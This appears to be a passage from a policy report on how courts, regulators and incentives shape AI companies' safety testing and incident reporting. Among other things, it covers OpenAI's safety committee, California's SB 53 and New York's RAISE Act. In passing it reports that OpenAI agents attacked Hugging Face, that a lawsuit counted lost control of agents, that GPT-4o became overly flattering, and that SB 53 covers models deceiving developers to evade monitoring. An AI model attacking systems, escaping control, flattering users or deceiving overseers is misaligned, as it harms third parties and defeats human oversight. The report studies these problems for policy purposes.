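Companies do not always attribute a change to an incident, even a serious one. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced security controls that add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the Hugging Face attack had made the work more urgent. Outsiders will struggle to isolate the effect of a court order if companies give mixed reasons even for changes that follow an obvious incident.

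### Song lyrics inside a model

Some problems are in the model itself and are hard to fix with a rollback. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. OpenAI's models had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs in answer to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised text was itself a copy under copyright law. It issued an injunction, and German law allows a fine of up to €250,000 for a breach. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

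Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that it can predict the next word. If a song appears often enough in the training data, the model can use those numbers to reproduce it. The lyrics aren't in a separate file that an engineer can delete, and the same numbers also help the model write German, recognise rhymes and answer unrelated questions.

OpenAI has three main ways to stop the lyrics from appearing:

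1. It can compare each answer with the protected lyrics and block a match before the user sees it. For nine songs, engineers could probably do this in days.
2. It can train the existing model further so that it refuses such requests. This takes longer, and a cleverly worded prompt may still get the lyrics out.
3. It can remove the songs from the training data and train a new model. That may take months and a great deal of computing power, and the new model would have to go through every launch test again.

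Filtering is quicker because it doesn't change the model, but for the same reason it may not satisfy the Munich ruling. If the stored lyrics are an unlawful copy, a filter hides the copy without removing it. A court might accept a filter if it were concerned mainly with what users receive, but strict enforcement could force OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the model. OpenAI also replaces its models often, so the versions GEMA tested could be gone before an appeal ends. Songwriters would benefit more from a check for memorised lyrics before each new model is released.

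None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filter and the developer cannot recall the copy. O'Brien and colleagues called their proposed restrictions largely unenforceable for such models. A court could order a hosting site to remove the weights, which would make them harder to find but leave existing copies in use.

It is hard to be certain that even a private model has been destroyed. The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its face-recognition models and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that an outsider cannot easily check such a statement, because a company can copy weights quickly and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

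### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The cases in the comparison are unusual because somebody intervened. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and found that nothing stopped the AI system in about 80 per cent of them. He took the 1,480 entries available in May 2026, used 80 to develop the method and had two language models code the other 1,400 separately. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

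Of the remaining incidents, 972 had no stop. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Courts and public authorities stopped 99 systems, about two in five of those stopped. They acted in only 8 per cent of all incidents. Private organisations stopped slightly more systems, 110, including cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers.

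Perez also asked what was missing in the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system. In 340, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. Only the remaining 126 needed new technology. On these figures, using existing authority or granting more could have helped in 87 per cent of these incidents.

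That percentage is probably too high. Perez classed the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that reliable screening is not technically possible. Classing those cases as technical instead would lower the figure. The two language models also gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent on what had stopped the system. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models matched, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

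Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete, so the 80 per cent includes some cases in which the company acted too late. The database also favours harms that reach the news, so it may omit quiet, successful interventions.

AI agents were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for other systems. In 35 cases, a way to stop an agent was possible in principle but did not exist, and in 30 of those the missing part was technology. The sample is small and includes 15 vehicles and only six software agents, but it suggests that a new legal power to halt agents will achieve less if developers have not built the means to halt them.

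### The committee that can halt OpenAI's releases

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a launch, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The board's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware protected through their review of OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025, the restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit parent.

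California agreed not to object in return for a series of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on safety:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.
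- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings and receive its information.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Delaware's statement also recognised the committee's power to stop a new product.

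OpenAI accepted these commitments to get its restructuring through, and they carry no daily penalty, so they are not a coercive order in the usual sense. A San Francisco court can still settle disputes under the California agreement. The nonprofit's board had already granted the committee its power in September 2024, and the attorneys general made that power harder to remove. The GM consent order similarly turned some of the company's existing promises into duties.

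Opinions differed on how much the power mattered. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

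Testimony from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has since weakened Weissman's argument. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had delayed launches many other times. Not For Private Gain, which quotes this testimony, found it encouraging but noted that it lacked detail about when and why the committee had used its powers.

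The coalition also doubts that the committee has enough resources to do its job. Its members serve part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help with oversight. Fortune (2025) describes a four-person panel whose concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to users' mental health. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not named the second director who must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

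The committee can use its authority only if employees report a problem in time, a difficulty the Hugging Face attack exposed. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June and advised that stopping it was not required. The agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. The test fell within the committee's remit, which on paper covers the safety of model development as well as releases, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee.

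### Who can say no?

A power to stop a release is easy to write into a policy, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether it is real. Under this proposal, any claim of control should include a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so.

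OpenAI's committee meets part of this test. Kolter is its named chair, but the committee makes the decision, while the paper calls for an individual who can answer for it afterwards. The dates are public. The committee's two formal delays give a count and show that it has used its authority, but the count came out in a trial rather than a regular report, and no independent observer has described what happened.

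Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the company's policy records no launch that the officer stopped. There is better evidence that the former Ranbaxy plant at Mohali used its authority to reject products, because FDA inspectors reviewed its record of 17 rejected batches of one heart medicine.

The number of launches a safety team stops can be misleading, though, because a team that stops none may have had no bad launches to stop or may have been too frightened to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. By that measure, the launches delayed by Kolter's requests for information may matter more than his committee's two formal requests.

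Naming one person may also lead to too much caution, since that person may block a useful product to avoid blame. The paper compares this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. It proposes judging the decision on the evidence available at the time, including whether the person replied to warnings in writing. That is fair in principle, but a company may find it hard to do when the public is angry after a disaster.

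### Lawyers or safety staff?

Arguably, orders mainly strengthen a company's lawyers. The Italian and Brazilian authorities asked for legal grounds, notices and signed statements. The Amsterdam case depended on what the companies could prove in court, and NHTSA's daily fines were for incomplete answers rather than unsafe cars. In each case, a lawyer could tell management exactly what penalty the next mistake might bring, which a safety researcher warning of an uncertain future harm usually can't do.

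This view fits the AI cases well, but Ranbaxy and Takata much less. Ranbaxy's decree gave a data officer the power to block applications, and Takata's safety officer reported directly to the board. The difference probably comes from what each authority wanted. A privacy regulator asks whether a company may use certain data, which is a legal question. A regulator worried about false test results or exploding airbags needs someone inside the company who understands tests.

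Lawyers and safety staff can also strengthen each other. A lawyer who has to tell a judge that a safeguard works needs a dated test result that only technical staff can supply. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both groups approve Cruise's crash reports. Legal expertise alone had not helped Cruise, because a deputy general counsel recognised the importance of the car's second movement but regulators still did not hear about it.

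OpenAI's committee kept the power to halt a release, written into an agreement with California that a deputy general counsel signed, but the company reorganised the people below the committee who find the problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the preparedness team as the third safety group that OpenAI has broken up, after those working on superalignment (the control of AI much more capable than people) and on readiness for human-level AI. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the preparedness team, and staff may do the same work elsewhere in the company. The agreement protects the committee's authority but does not set a minimum number of safety researchers or guarantee them direct access to Kolter.

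## When penalties lead companies to hide problems

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release only if somebody finds the danger and reports it, and a harsh penalty can discourage people from doing either. Ranbaxy's staff overwrote failed tests, Cruise omitted from two reports to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the companies behind Grok had not tested the prompts that worried the judge most. Hiding problems and avoiding tests need different remedies, because a penalty that deters companies from hiding problems can give them more reason not to test for them.

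### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when someone who has caused harm will admit it. Suppose an authority checks companies with probability p and charges any offender it finds a penalty s. An offender who comes forward pays a smaller sum, r, and avoids the check. Confessing pays if

r ≤ p × s

If the authority catches one offender in five and fines it €10 million, the expected fine is €2 million. A company will confess only if confessing costs it €2 million or less, so the authority has to take at least 80 per cent off the fine. The discount has to be larger when the chance of detection is lower. An authority that already has most of the evidence can get a confession with a very small discount.

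At exactly €2 million, the discount doesn't make the offence more attractive, because the offender expects to lose the same amount either way. The authority saves the cost of investigating everyone who confesses.

The basic model assumes that offenders know what they have done and how likely they are to be caught, and that a check always reveals the truth. Kaplow and Shavell show that confession schemes keep their advantage when checks sometimes go wrong or offenders dislike risk. Ignorance is harder to deal with, and they give the example of a company that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer that has not yet tested a model is in a similar position, so a discount for confessing may have no effect until the developer decides to test it.

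### When checking makes a company worse off

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines a company's decision whether to monitor its staff. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restates the argument with an example in which a company must pay a penalty whenever the authorities discover that an employee has broken the law. If the company doesn't monitor its staff, five employees break the law and the authorities discover one case in five. If it monitors them, only three break the law, but the authorities discover half the cases, partly because they can demand the company's own records. Monitoring therefore reduces violations but raises the average number of penalties from 1 to 1.5.

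The company expects to pay one penalty if it doesn't monitor, and one and a half penalties plus the cost of monitoring if it does. Monitoring spares society two offences, but the company loses money by doing it. A higher penalty doesn't help. If the authorities multiply it by ten, the company expects to pay ten times the original penalty without monitoring and fifteen times with it.

The result depends on how much monitoring reduces offences and how much it raises the chance of discovery. In a second example, monitoring reduces the offences to two and raises the chance of discovery only to one in three. The company then expects to pay two-thirds of a penalty, so a large enough penalty would persuade it to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman assume that companies maximise profit and that employees cannot pay fines large enough to deter them. They also assume some chance that the authorities will obtain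 what the company finds, which fits AI developers well because they keep detailed logs.

They propose a high penalty that a court would reduce if the company monitored, investigated and reported properly. A company that did all of this would still pay enough to make the offence unprofitable. But the court has to know what proper monitoring is. It can easily check whether a securities firm recorded its brokers' phone calls, but it will struggle to judge whether somebody listened to them carefully. Courts will have a similar problem judging AI testing because it follows no common standard.

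Coffee (2022), a scholar of corporate law, answers critics who conclude from such arguments that harsh penalties on companies are counterproductive. Coffee thinks these penalties deter managers least, although managers can do the most to monitor and change a company's behaviour. If Coffee is right, a penalty that gives the company perfect incentives may still fail to influence the manager who approves a launch.

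### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

A company can also lose money from a bad test result even if no authority punishes the company, because customers pay less for a product they know to be risky. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares companies that must publish what they learn with companies that may keep quiet. The figures below are invented but follow the paper's model. The product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and the company doesn't know which until it pays for a test.

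| Situation | Company's profit |
|---|---|
| Customers know the product is safe | 144 |
| Customers know the product is risky | 64 |
| No test, under a duty to publish | 100 |
| Silence, with no duty to publish | 81 |

Silence does a company some harm when publication is voluntary, because customers suspect it is hiding a bad result. But they don't assume the worst, since some silent companies haven't tested.

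If a company must publish its test results, it earns 144 after a good result and 64 after a bad one, an average of 104. It earns 100 if it doesn't test, so the test is worth only 4. If publication is voluntary, the company announces a good result and says nothing about a bad one. It then averages 112.5, compared with 81 if it doesn't test, so the test is worth 31.5. A company whose test costs 10 will therefore run it only if it may hide the result.

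Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Under a duty to publish, customers learn about bad results, but companies produce fewer results of any kind. The effect disappears if companies must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, because customers then don't need to know the risk. It remains if companies pay only when they have been careless.

The model also leaves out any requirement to test. If the government could require exactly the right tests, a duty to publish would not have this drawback. American rules already require bicycle brakes to be tested with a 150-pound rider, for example, but not with a heavier one. Regulators would have to decide what to measure in AI models whose abilities change every few months.

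### A defect that costs 100 to report

The same reasoning applies to a ban. Suppose a company's model has a defect, and a ban over it would cost the company 100. If the company looks for the defect, it finds and reports it, and loses 100. If it doesn't look, there is a 25 per cent chance that outsiders find the defect, in which case the company loses 100 plus an extra penalty, S. If tests are free, looking pays only if

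0.25 × (100 + S) > 100

S must therefore exceed 300, three times the cost of the ban itself. If the authority halves the loss for a company that reports, S need exceed only 100. Outside testing changes the result even more:

| Chance that outsiders find the defect | Extra penalty needed if reporting costs 100 | Extra penalty needed if reporting costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 900 | More than 400 |
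| 25% | More than 300 | More than 100 |
| 50% | More than 100 | Any |
| 80% | More than 25 | None |

An authority that can't impose enormous penalties has good reason to pay for outside tests. A large penalty may exceed what the company can pay, and the excess adds no deterrence.

Testing costs money, and most tests find nothing. If the model has only a 10 per cent chance of containing the defect and the test costs 5, testing costs the company 15 on average, including the risk of a ban. S would then have to exceed 500, rather than 300, to make testing worthwhile.

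A company has much more reason to test before launch than after. If it can repair an unreleased model for 20, including the cost of the delay, testing is better than accepting a 25 per cent chance of losing 100, even without an extra penalty. After launch, the operator of a hosted chatbot may also be able to repair the defect without telling anyone. That makes users safer, but other developers don't learn that their models may have the same fault.

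The example also leaves out lawsuits from injured users, the loss of customers' trust, and employees who talk to outsiders. All three could give a company more reason to look for defects. But a manager who expects to change jobs before anyone finds the defect may not care about any of them.

### What car makers and polluters did

Companies' reporting records give some evidence about these incentives. *Hiding in the Herd* examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years, using a statistical model in which one event can make further events more likely. It found that 73 per cent of the recalls came in clusters. A cluster typically formed after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, and an average of 7.6 recalls followed the first.

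The first company in a cluster of recalls suffered a share-price penalty up to 67 per cent larger than those of the companies that followed. The advantage of following shrank as time passed after the first recall, so a company holding back an announcement had reason to make it soon after a rival's.

The pattern suggests that some companies wait for another to announce a recall first. In a university account of the research, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, Roddel (2021) says the timing may be conscious or unconscious. But announcement dates don't show when each company knew about its defect, and car makers that share a supplier may discover the same fault at the same time. The stock market result is more direct evidence of a motive to wait than the clustered recalls are of actual waiting.

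A reporting schedule can give a company less opportunity to hold a report until a rival is in trouble, because it limits the company's choice of when to publish. Anthropic's policy, for example, is to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. A company on a schedule can still decide what to put in each report.

Pollution reports provide evidence on the effect of reducing fines for self-reporting. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived the punitive part of its fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct violations. It can still recover the money a company saved by breaking the rules.

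*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under this policy with violations the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and many concerned paperwork rather than pollution. Companies may have found more small violations than large ones, but they also had the most to lose from reporting the large ones. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's formula, in which a discount works better when the chance of being caught is higher.

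### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has the best-known system for limiting penalties in return for reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about the near miss.

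The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the authority that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before analysing the reports, and sends out warnings about hazards.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and not involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate using evidence from other sources and record the violation, but it waives the punishment.

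The system has collected around two million reports, so the protection evidently persuades people to report. The system's effect on accidents is harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over those decades. Reporting is voluntary, so an increase in reports may mean that pilots made more mistakes or only that they reported more of them.

AI developers could report near misses to a similar body with no power to punish, but anonymity would be much harder to provide because only a handful of companies have the most capable models, compared with hundreds of thousands of American pilots. A report about an unusual failure could identify the developer even without its name. The condition that a mistake be inadvertent would also exclude many of the most important decisions. A manager who launches a model despite a worrying test result does so deliberately,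 unlike a pilot who misreads an altitude.

### What California and New York require

California and New York both require developers of advanced AI to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

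| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can act | The attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

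The New York deadline comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains that an office within the regulator can also accept federal standards for incident reports in place of New York's.

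California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so the most relevant category is a fourth one, which covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

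Under this fourth category, a developer doesn't have to report deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it, so the law doesn't punish a company for running that test. This exception also means officials may not hear about a disturbing result until the developer next summarises its risk assessments.

SB 53 requires those summaries when a large developer releases a new model. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, normally every three months. It must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses such risks. But the law prescribes no particular tests, so a developer that promises fewer assessments will have fewer results to disclose, which is the effect Polinsky and Shavell predict. Public criticism and customers' expectations may prevent this, but the law relies heavily on them.

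The penalties are small compared with what reporting a defect could cost a company. If disclosure might lead to a ban costing $100 million, an extra penalty of $1 million would make it worthwhile for the company to look for defects only if outsiders had more than a 99 per cent chance of finding them. Even with New York's $3 million penalty, that chance would have to be above 97 per cent.

That comparison assumes a report will lead to a ban, but neither law lets officials halt a model. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California can pass incident reports to the federal government, which took Fable 5 offline. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which protects a company from bad publicity but not from other officials who may have stronger powers.

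Employees can also alert authorities to problems that companies hide. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing covered staff for disclosing information about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that staff must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach exists, and may report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protected recipients do not include journalists. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

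The new protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not cover a danger that breaks no law. Staff in New York depend mainly on that state's general labour law.

### When a test result becomes evidence

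A company's lawyers may worry less about a $1 million penalty than about how a test report could be used against the company in court. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If engineers tell a lawyer that a model helped a tester plan an attack, the conversation may be privileged, but the company can't use that privilege to hide that the test happened.

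Courts also protect documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Routine tests before a launch probably don't qualify, because the company would run them anyway. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A lawyer had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for its business.

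Lawyers can respond to the threat of penalties by keeping less in writing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with people who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing final reports or recommendations, which made it harder for companies to learn from an attack. AI developers face similar pressures, but interviews about breaches can't show how often lawyers discourage written reports on model tests.

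California's recent lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own count of how often it lost control of its agents, which gives other developers a reason to be cautious about keeping such counts. A company that had not counted would have had no number to give, but it might also have had no defence, since the Amsterdam judge treated the lack of test results as a reason to rule against Grok's owners.

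There is little direct public evidence that AI companies test or record less because of legal exposure. The clearest documented change is that OpenAI made weaker promises under SB 53, but this doesn't show that it ran fewer tests. Testimony from a neighbouring field is stronger. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta disputed their account.

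OpenAI published a frank account of the update that made GPT-4o too flattering, despite the risk that claimants would use it against the company. But the public had already seen the fault, and openness can help a company regain customers' trust. A company has much more to lose by describing a danger nobody else has noticed.

SB 53 addresses part of the records problem. A developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full information for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules preserve written records, but not findings that staff only discussed by phone.

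### What each remedy would cost

Reducing penalties for companies that report problems promptly is the most obvious remedy, but it can make misconduct profitable. Suppose a company gains 40 by skipping a safety check. In the earlier example, with an extra penalty of 100 and a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 50, so the company does the check. If an authority charges only 30 to companies that confess, the company can skip the check, confess and keep 10.

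*Profitable Misconduct* (2026) argues that, for this reason, such discounts can increase social harm. Its other objection concerns managers' pay. ProMarket reports that Anat Admati, Nate Atkinson and Paul Pfleiderer argue that companies can blunt the effect of penalties by adjusting what they pay managers. For example, a board could give a manager an early-launch bonus larger than the manager's share of any later fine.

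The EPA's policy deals with the first objection by letting the agency take back whatever the company gained. That would be difficult with an AI model because nobody can say exactly how much a company earned by launching two weeks early. A regulator could still set the discount cautiously and refuse it to a company that had broken the same rule before.

A separate penalty for concealment should make companies more likely to report what they know. But if the authority imposes the penalty S only on companies that knew about a defect, a company that never looked has an expected loss of 25, however large S is, so it will never choose to test and lose 100. The penalty discourages companies from avoiding tests only if it also covers defects they should have found. NHTSA already applies such a standard to recalls. Applying it to AI would require agreement on what a careful developer tests.

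Outside evaluators can find a defect even if the company doesn't want to know about it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that monitors hired by the company always will. The company can withhold information from them or quietly persuade them to be less thorough, and insiders usually understand the business better. To prevent this, Ranbaxy's consent decree let the expert meet the FDA without the company present. An evaluator chosen and paid by a regulator would be even more independent, but the company would have to trust more outsiders with its most valuable secrets.

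Protecting employees who disclose problems makes it riskier for a company to hide them. Suppose a company would lose 100 by reporting a defect and 200 if it hid the defect and was caught. If protection raises the chance of being caught from 25 to 60 per cent, the expected loss from hiding the defect rises from 50 to 120, which is more than the loss from reporting it. However, protection doesn't help if the company never ran the test that would have revealed the defect. A company worried about leaks could also show its test results to fewer people, which would weaken its own launch decisions. Anthropic has promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to restrict results in this way, but it can change that policy.

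Employees involved in misconduct may know the most about it and have the strongest reason to stay silent. Angelucci and Han examine whether authorities should reduce penalties for such employees when they come forward, and note that schemes designed for them are rare. An engineer who signed off on a false test result might speak in return for immunity. But a generous offer could also encourage people to take part in the deception, knowing they could later escape punishment by reporting it.
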